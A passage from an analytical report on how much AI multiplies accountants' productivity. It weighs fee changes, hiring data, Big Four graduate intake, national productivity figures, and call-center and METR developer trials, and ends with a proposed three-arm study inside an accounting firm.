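| Fixed, cut by 14% | $688 | $13,760 | $27,520 |

If the accountant charges by the hour and serves 40 clients, output doubles but revenue doesn't change, so revenue per worker doesn't show the multiplier of 2. The accountant is slightly worse off, because the software costs money and 20 new clients are hard to find. With a fixed fee per client, the accountant earns twice as much from 40 clients, or the same from the original 20 in half the hours.

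Accountants and clients may disagree about who should get the savings from AI. Black and colleagues cite a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey of tax professionals whose firms had adopted AI, in which 40% thought it would raise their fees and 42% expected no change. In Black and colleagues' experiment, taxpayers named a lower price for help from AI than from a human, whichever kind of check they were offered. The researchers suggest people may simply believe human services cost more.

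Clients might keep paying the old price if AI improves the work. Half of the finance leaders in a survey covered by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. But among clients of professional firms in general, nearly 80% say quality improvements from AI matter when they choose a firm, and only 6% think most firms deliver them, according to a Thomson Reuters report summarized in CPA.com's newsletter. Karbon found that whether owners would pay more for a firm that uses AI depended on how fast their business was growing.

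### Clients who ask for a discount

KPMG, which sells audits, has asked for such a discount as a buyer. KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's firms worldwide, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find a new auditor if it didn't, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times as *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, 2026). Company filings show that the fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%.

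The filings confirm the cut but not the reason for it. KPMG International also argued that its books were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. Neither firm would discuss the negotiation. If the cut came entirely from hours that AI saved, the multiplier would be 416/357, or 1.17. It could be higher if Grant Thornton kept part of the saving, or lower if the other two arguments account for most of the cut.

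KPMG International told the newspaper that developing and running AI systems can add costs, and that AI's biggest effect would probably be on audit quality. Grant Thornton said its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology. Most clients hadn't received a discount by then. A November 2025 European survey by the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics found that average audit fees had risen in every country but one.

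Consultancies came under similar pressure in August 2026, when companies demanded savings from Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms (The Irish Times, *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients as AI upends industry*, 2026). In Sweden, Stenlund's *Konsulter blir överflödiga när bolag tar hem arbetet* (2026) reports that companies want lower prices, new fee models and smaller teams, and that AI tools now let them do parts of large IT projects that used to require many consultants. Being able to do the work themselves puts them in a strong position to negotiate fees.

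Small clients could gain the same advantage. If bookkeeping software costs a restaurant owner $100 a month and takes 3 hours of their time, worth $50 an hour, the books cost $250 a month. An accountant who charges $800 then has to justify the other $550 with better accuracy, advice or a name that a bank will trust. Harrison (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Accounting, But It May Destroy the Business Model*, thinks clients now need someone to raise questions they hadn't thought to ask. An accountant can charge for that, but it takes time with each client, so a firm that protects its fees this way gives up some of its productivity multiplier.

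## Headcount and output across companies

If one accountant now did the work of five, the change would be easy to see. With the same amount of work to do, companies and accounting firms would need only a fifth of their accountants, and job postings, payrolls and graduate hiring would fall. If cheaper accounting brought in five times as much work, accountants would keep their jobs, but firms' accounts would show much higher revenue per employee unless fees fell by close to four-fifths. If other office workers had gained as much as accountants, national productivity would jump too.

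### Job postings from before generative AI

Gallemore's remark that two people might replace 10 or 20 junior accountants accompanied a study of 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023. Gallemore conducted it with two University of North Carolina colleagues and Jens Böke of the University of Münster. They looked for "AI specialists", who combine AI skills with accounting work. Each such hire was associated with about five fewer postings that required accounting skills, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler, and about two fewer for traditional accounting jobs such as auditor or tax specialist.

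A specialist's software works for the whole department, so a productivity multiplier has to count everyone the company hires, not just the specialists. AI roles made up less than 3% of postings in each area of accounting. Suppose a company posts 100 accounting jobs, three of them for AI specialists. If each specialist replaces five traditional jobs, the company would have posted 97 + 15, or 112, without them. If the amount of work was the same, the multiplier is 112/100, or 1.12. Counting only the traditional accounting jobs, it is 112/97, or about 1.15.

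Companies that invested more in accounting AI also filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid about $425,000 less for their audits. Their tax forecasts were about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Profitability and tax rates didn't change, and neither did the likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects a serious error in accounts it has already published. Filing sooner doesn't show how many hours of work anyone saved. The result on restatements is reassuring but incomplete, because an error made in 2023 may not surface for years.

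These are all associations. Companies chose whether to hire AI specialists, and one that moved its bookkeeping abroad in the same year would have posted fewer accounting jobs anyway. The study also looks at machine learning and language processing from before generative AI. Today's agents can do much more of the work, so the effect could now be larger, but the postings can't show by how much.

### Companies that spend the most on AI

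More recent data point the other way on jobs. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines payment records from Ramp, the finance software company that helped make APEX-Accounting, with staff records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. It follows 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026, and counts a firm as an AI adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

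The researchers split the adopters by early spending per employee. The top third spent about $34 per employee a month, and the rest spent less than $3. Adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they bought AI, so the researchers compared each adopter with firms that adopted later.

Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders' staff grew 10.2% more than the comparison firms' staff, and their entry-level staff grew 12% more. The lighter spenders showed no detectable change. Finance staff grew 4.6% at the heavy spenders, which was marginally significant, and fell 1.2% at the others, which was not statistically significant.

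A firm can add staff and still have a high multiplier. If its output doubled while its staff grew by 10.2%, its multiplier would be 1.8. The study tracks staff and AI spending but not output, though its finance figures allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. If finance work grows in line with total staff, then 4.6% more finance staff supported 10.2% more employees, a multiplier of about 1.05. Even that small gain may be noise, because finance's share of total staff didn't measurably change.

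Among the lighter spenders, the margin of error for the change in finance staff runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 2%, so the typical firm that bought a few AI subscriptions hasn't halved its finance team. The heavy spenders are a weaker test because they averaged 27 employees. Many probably had only one or two people in finance, too few to cut by four-fifths.

This study is weak evidence for the conclusion Blake Oliver draws from it, that accounting firms are making a mistake if they cut junior hiring because of AI. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. In professional and technical services, which includes accounting firms, heavy spenders grew by about 7%, which could be chance. The heavy spenders' staff numbers also differed from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before adoption,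 so some of their growth might have happened anyway. Ramp, which sells AI tools to finance teams, benefits if spending on AI looks like a sign of success.

Staff records also leave out freelancers, so a company that replaces an outside bookkeeper with software shows no change in headcount. Kharazian and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Stevens, who found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

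### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots. They found that chatbots had no effect on either through December 2024, even among people who used them daily or reported large gains. Their Danish surveys put the average time saving at 3%.

Recorded hours are a poor measure of a productivity multiplier, because an accountant who finishes the reconciliations early usually gets other work and still records a full week. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI's output and writing rules for its use. Where employers promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks.

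Staffing is a better test, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect there either. Compared with other workplaces, those that encouraged chatbots didn't hire fewer people, lose more staff, or change their mix of junior and senior employees. Some may have expanded while others cut back, and those changes could cancel out. The researchers' data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, so they couldn't check whether the same staff were producing more.

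The gains were largest where employers encouraged AI, paid for it and trained people to use it. In those workplaces, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, which is equivalent to a productivity multiplier of at least 1.14 on an eight-hour day.

### How many accountants there are

The United States had 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and government forecasters expect 5% more by 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%, or 94,300 jobs, over the same period. Together, the two groups would lose about 21,500 of their 3.2 million jobs, or less than 1% in ten years. If AI made each worker even 1.5 times as productive over the long term, the amount of accounting work would have to grow a lot for employment to fall so little. The forecasters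 could be wrong about AI.

The monthly job counts are more recent but noisier. Firms that sell accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services lost 5,400 jobs in May 2026, while American employers overall added 172,000, according to Cohn's *Accounting loses 5,400 jobs despite strong overall report* (2026). The loss is equivalent to less than 0.2% of the country's accountants and clerks. The count includes payroll processors but not accountants in companies' own finance departments.

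Young workers show a clearer change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, through June 2026. They sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Humlum and Vestergaard also drew on these ratings when they chose accountants as a highly exposed group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

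If AI caused the whole 19% gap and the amount of work stayed the same, the multiplier for young workers would be 1/(1 − 0.19), or 1.23. The true figure could well be lower, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

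Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the drop, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing adopters with other firms has problems. For example, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work, long before it buys any.

### Junior hiring at the Big Four

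The four largest accounting firms cut their British intake of graduates and apprentices by 17%, from 6,500 in 2023 to 5,400 in 2025, according to the Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). KPMG made the steepest cut, from 1,399 graduates to 942, according to City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work*. Deloitte cut its intake by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%.

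The first article attributes the cuts to a decline in advisory work, while the second attributes the same cuts to AI. PwC later cut its entry-level intake from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025 (Tech.co's *PwC Set To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs As Chief Looks To AI*). Its UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, said the biggest reason was weak productivity in the British economy (Fortune, 2025).

The fall may have ended at PwC. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the firm again hired about 1,300 young people in 2026. Amitrano rejected the idea that AI is reducing their number and expects hiring to rise again across professional services. Paul Griggs, who runs PwC in the United States, says the American firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists, according to Stan. Both men have reason to present PwC favorably, since it wants ambitious graduates to apply and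 clients to see it as a leader in AI.

Fewer departures would also reduce hiring, because the Big Four count on many graduates leaving once they qualify. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that graduates are now leaving more slowly because of both AI and a weak economy. In July 2026, KPMG and Deloitte were offering British staff redundancy packages above the legal minimum (Ward-Brennan, *Revealed*, 2026). Firms might do this if too few people were leaving.

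Intake also changes by more than firms' need for juniors does. If trainees stay for three years, a firm that decides it needs 6% fewer of them can get there in one year by cutting that year's intake by 18%. A 17% cut in intake would imply a multiplier of 1.2 if it lasted and AI explained all of it, but the firms' need for juniors may have fallen by much less.

### Revenue per employee

A firm that serves more clients with the same people should earn more per employee, unless it passes the savings on to clients. Ellen Choi, founder of the advisory firm Edgefield Group, says in Accounting Today's *Tech spending outpaces people spending as firms adopt AI* that firms are budgeting to grow with the same headcount, or to keep the same revenue as people leave. Jack Castonguay of Surgent, which trains accountants, says firms believe AI could replace up to a third of their new hires. If they are right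 and the amount of work stays the same, the multiplier for those entry-level jobs would be up to 1.5.

Others in the same article describe the results so far as modest. Jim Bourke of Withum doubts that many firms have earned the return they expected on AI. Kelly Fisher of Wipfli, another large American firm, says AI has more often raised costs than cut them, and that firms have been slow to replace people who leave. Choi also thinks the gap between firms that use AI and those that don't is still small, partly because clients rarely change accountants.

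Even a firm that achieves this kind of growth may have a small multiplier. Suppose a firm's revenue grows by 8% a year and its fees rise by 4% a year, while its staff stays the same. Each employee then does about 3.8% more work each year. At that rate, output per person would take about 18 years to double, and EY would need it to double to meet Truncale's hope of doubling in size with the same workforce.

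### Output per hour in the whole economy

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the bureau's figures for the past two years.

Accountants and clerks are about 2% of American workers, so even if they all doubled their output, national output per hour would rise by only about 1%. But sellers of AI make similar claims about most office work. Suppose office work that AI could help with takes up 40% of all working hours. If AI doubled output in those hours, the same total output would need 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 80%, of the hours, and output per hour would rise by 25%. Spread over three years, that would be almost 8% a year.

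By the same formula, a 2.1% rise in output per hour would correspond to a one-year gain of about 5% in office work if AI caused the whole rise. Output per hour grows in most years without AI, so AI's contribution is probably smaller.

### Why the figures could miss a real multiplier

Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms adopting a new technology first spend money and working hours on training, new software and new procedures, and output rises only later. Humlum and Vestergaard see this pattern in Denmark, and they recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In Kharazian and colleagues' study, heavy spenders' staff had grown by about 2% three months after adoption and about 21% after a year.

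Firms may also avoid layoffs. If 15% of a firm's accountants leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, 72% remain after two years and about a fifth after ten. So a firm with a multiplier of five could look only moderately smaller for some time. But such a firm would almost completely stop hiring juniors, and the Big Four's British firms still hired 5,400 people in 2025.

A productivity gain may also not show up in headcount when accountants are scarce. Suppose a firm has work for ten accountants but can find only eight. If AI lets the eight do all of it, the multiplier is 1.25, but the firm's headcount stays at eight. This could be common. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (2026) reports an industry body's estimate that Australia will be 6,000 accountants short by 2030, largely because of the cost of degrees. The Big Four firms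 there are now recruiting graduates in other subjects.

Growing demand has the same effect. If accounting work grows by 3% a year for three years and the number of accountants stays the same, each one does about 9% more.

### How large a multiplier the figures allow

The table converts the main results into multipliers, assuming that AI caused the whole change and that the amount of work stayed the same.

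| Measure | Change | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting postings at US public companies, 2014–2023 | 100 instead of 112 | 1.12 |
| Finance staff at US firms that spend lightly on AI | At most about 5% fewer | 1.05 |
| US workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, to June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers | 1.23 |
| Big Four intake in the UK, 2023–2025 | 17% fewer | 1.20 |
| US output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% higher | 1.05 on office work |

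The first assumption probably makes these figures too high, and the second may make them too low. But the larger claims fit only if the amount of work grew enormously. If the typical junior at a British Big Four firm had reached a multiplier of 2 by 2025, an intake of 5,400 would do as much work as 10,800 juniors would have done in 2023, so the amount of junior work would have had to rise by two-thirds in two years. For a multiplier of 5, it would have had to more than quadruple, at a time when advisory work was shrinking.

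A typical multiplier of 2 or more is therefore very hard to reconcile with these figures, at least up to 2025 for the Big Four and up to mid-2026 for young American workers. Multipliers of 1.1 or 1.2 fit easily, because a few years of ordinary growth in demand could hide them. Exceptional firms could also exist without moving the averages much. If one accountant in 50 had a multiplier of 5 and AI did nothing for the others, the average would be only 1.08.

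## Whether early gains last as the tools improve

Most of the figures so far were measured only once, often with software that has since been replaced. An accountant who saved an hour a day in 2025 might save less by 2027 because old habits return, or far more because agents have improved. The best evidence on whether gains last comes from outside accounting, in a call center and in open-source software development, where researchers measured workers more than once.

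### Five months in a call center

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 technical-support workers at a large American software company. Most were in the Philippines and answered online chats from small American businesses, and half of the chats were about payroll, taxes or account access. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually gave some of them an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during chats. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

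Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more chats per hour, a multiplier of 1.15. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second, and stayed level until the data ended about five months after adoption, which is less than a full accounting year.

Workers with less than a month in the job gained the most from AI, and those with more than a year gained nothing. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), about a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, likewise reports that AI shortened chats but may have disrupted the work of top performers.

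A worker's gain could therefore fade with experience. New workers with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved chats per hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten. The workers with the assistant kept improving and passed 3 chats per hour after five months, so it did more than shorten their training. An accounting firm that responds to such gains by hiring fewer juniors would have fewer of the people who gain most.

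When the assistant crashed, for minutes or hours at a time, workers still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it. The improvement was small after one month of use and larger after three, and it appeared only among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual.

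If people learn from AI, testing them without it no longer shows how they worked before they had it. Suppose a bookkeeper needs 8 hours for the restaurant's books by hand and 5 with AI, a multiplier of 1.6. After a year of learning from the software, the bookkeeper might need 6.5 hours by hand, and a new test would give a multiplier of 1.3. A bookkeeper who got rusty and needed 10 hours by hand would have a multiplier of 2. The books take 5 hours with AI in every case, so the measured multiplier can change even when the bookkeeper's speed with AI does not.

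### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 programmers. They completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 inside a code editor.

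Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a multiplier of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models. The developers knew their code well and their projects had high standards, which left little room for AI to help. An accountant who has kept a client's books for ten years is in a similar position. The developers' mistaken beliefs about how much time they saved matter more widely, because most figures on accountants' time savings are self-reported.

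In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, a multiplier of 1.22, and the new developers 4% less time, a multiplier of 1.04, according to METR (2026). The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect in either group could be zero.

METR thinks the true gains are larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

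A developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI makes that developer much faster. The developers in the first trial thought AI saved them time when it didn't, and AI can make work more pleasant without making it quicker. The withheld tasks are stronger evidence, since a developer is unlikely to mistake 20 hours of work for 2.

### Why an early figure could shrink

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 23.9% gain when they compared workers with and without the assistant, allowing only for the month and the office. The gain fell to 15.2% when they also allowed for each worker's earlier record and time in the job, so more than a third of the apparent gain came from differences between the workers. Those who eventually got the assistant had resolved 2.0 chats per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did.

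An early estimate with this bias falls as more people adopt the tool, even if nobody's own gain shrinks. In the call center, workers who joined later gained about as much in their first month as the early ones, but managers had decided who went first. Accountants usually decide for themselves when to adopt a tool, so the drop could be larger. METR's second trial had the opposite bias, since the people who relied most on AI left the sample. If the same happened in an accounting trial repeated every year, the measured gain could fall for that reason alone.

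**People automated the easiest tasks first.** Suppose AI saves an accountant 12 of 40 hours in its first year by coding transactions, and another 2 hours in its second by drafting accruals. The multiplier still rises, from 1.43 (40/28) to 1.54 (40/26). As the easy tasks run out, the multiplier grows more slowly but does not fall.

The easiest tasks don't always bring the largest gains. In the call center, AI cut chat times by about 10% for the most common problems, 14% for fairly rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle the common problems, and the AI had probably seen too few examples of the rarest.

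The call center's gains held for five months, and workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. In Karbon's surveys of accountants, reported savings rose slightly from one year to the next. These results give no evidence that gains fade quickly as the novelty wears off, but they don't rule out a slow decline over several years.

**Skills and checking decline.** Yao cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4% afterward. In a high-school mathematics trial, students with ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on exams taken without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints avoided that loss.

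Yao also followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces. Those whose practice records looked AI-assisted improved less, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as solving more problems on the first try, so some of the users counted as AI-assisted may not have used it.

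The call center's outages suggest the opposite, perhaps because workers still handled every conversation and saw how customers reacted. An accountant who approves an agent's reconciliation may never find out whether it was right. If reviewers can no longer spot errors such as a new oven booked as a repair, the hours saved stay the same but the work gets worse, so the multiplier at equal quality falls. Even in the call center, the best workers began following the AI's suggestions more often, although the quality of their chats had slipped.

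**People may spend the time they save on less valuable work.** In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. An accountant might likewise produce a weekly report that a restaurant owner doesn't read.

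Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this makes a gain of more than double plausible for individual researchers, still far below eightfold. He adds that others at METR disagree. By Amdahl's law, if half of a researcher's time went to work other than coding, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. An eightfold rise in code would then mostly reflect more code per project.

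When rivals adopt the same tools, competition can push fees down, as may have happened to KPMG International's auditor. Lower fees reduce a firm's profit from AI but not its productivity multiplier.

### Why it could grow

Early gains could grow as models improve. The ten developers who returned for METR's second trial were probably slower with AI in the first trial and probably faster less than a year later. OpenAI's estimate of the productivity multiplier after review rose from 0.87 with GPT-4o to 1.12 with GPT-5, and Google's score on Mercor's accounting test more than doubled between July and November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability.

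In November 2026 METR published an assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence for that share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

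The estimate is uncertain, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't surprise it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that the figure falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

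METR measured how fast models improve, not how much more people produce with them. For accounting, the main consequence of faster improvement is that published figures go out of date sooner. If models improve twice as fast as before, a trial that takes two years to publish describes tools as outdated as four-year-old tools used to be. Tasks with clear answers, such as bank reconciliations, probably benefit most. METR cautions that this progress may not carry over to less defined work, such as deciding what a $900 cash withdrawal was for.

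Better models don't automatically save people more time. Call-center workers who joined later started with an updated version of the assistant, but their first-month gains were about the same as those of workers who joined earlier. Benchmarks can also overstate progress. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard test.

Redesigning the work could increase the gains from better models. In the call center, chats became 8.5% shorter, which alone would give a multiplier of 1.09. But workers also handled more chats at once, so they got through about 15% more per hour. An accountant could also work in parallel, calling one client while agents reconcile the accounts of three others. Some developers in METR's second trial already worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to measure.

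The largest growth would come from agents that finish whole tasks reliably. In the earlier restaurant example, raising the share of correct books from 25% to 90% took the multiplier from 1 to almost 3. Coding agents may already be having this effect. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

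Those are estimates from memory, and the 1.3 is for a time when METR's first trial measured 0.84 in a different group of developers. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

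### What "the gain doesn't last" can mean

Accountants who say early gains don't last could mean that the hours saved have shrunk, that the savings now go to clients, or that the old figure is for a tool nobody uses any more. Suppose the restaurant's books take 8 hours by hand and the accountant charges $800 a month. In the first year, AI cuts the work to 5 hours. The table shows three invented versions of the third year.

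| | Hours per client | Fee | Multiplier | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | $800 | 1 | $100 |
| First year with AI | 5 | $800 | 1.6 | $160 |
| Third year: the hours creep back | 7 | $800 | 1.14 | $114 |
| Third year: clients get the saving | 5 | $500 | 1.6 | $100 |
| Third year: a better tool arrives | 2.5 | $800 | 3.2 | $320 |

Revenue per hour falls by almost the same amount whether the hours creep back up or clients get the saving, so a firm that tracks only that figure would struggle to tell which has happened, though the remedies differ. If the hours have crept back up, the firm has to find out where they went, for example into extra reports or correcting mistakes. If clients get the saving, the accountant is as productive as before, and the firm can earn more only by finding more clients or selling something else.

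The first-year multiplier of 1.6 in the last row was accurate but is now too low. Much of the disagreement about accountants probably arises because one side cites trials with GPT-4 and the other talks about agents released this year.

Gains can shrink because declining skills and time spent on other work raise the hours, or because competition lowers the fee. The bias from keen adopters makes the first year's gain look larger than it was, without changing any row in the table.

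### A study that could tell them apart

An accounting firm could distinguish between these possibilities by comparing three ways of doing the work at the same time. Suppose it has 20 accountants with 20 restaurant clients each. The firm randomly assigns each accountant's clients to the three methods, so that for two years the accountant does five clients' books by hand, five with the AI software as it was in the first month, and ten with the latest version. Software records the accountants' hours, including review and later corrections, and the firm records every client's fee. Reviewers who don't know how the books were prepared recheck a sample.

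- If the gap in hours between the books done by hand and those done with the old version narrows, the saving itself is shrinking.
- If that gap holds while fees fall, clients are getting the money.
- If the latest version pulls ahead of the old one, the early figure is out of date.

The accountants' speed without AI could also change, as seems to have happened in the call center. To detect this, the firm would need a few more accountants who never use AI. If the 20 became slower by hand than these colleagues, they would be losing skill, and if they became faster, they would be learning from the software. The firm would also have to keep the old version running for two years, which its vendor might not allow.

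Drawing lots would stop accountants from holding back the clients whose work they least want to do by hand, the way developers in METR's study held back tasks. It wouldn't stop them from quitting or secretly using AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to reduce refusals, and a future survey that takes AI away from some people for a month. The typical respondent to its 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay.

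Cost is probably the main reason no firm has done this. If the 100 restaurants whose books are done by hand each take three extra hours a month, two years of the study would take 7,200 extra hours, which would cost $432,000 at $60 an hour. Measuring only the first and last three months would cut the cost to $108,000 and still show whether the gain had changed, but it would miss any temporary dip while the accountants adjusted to a new version.
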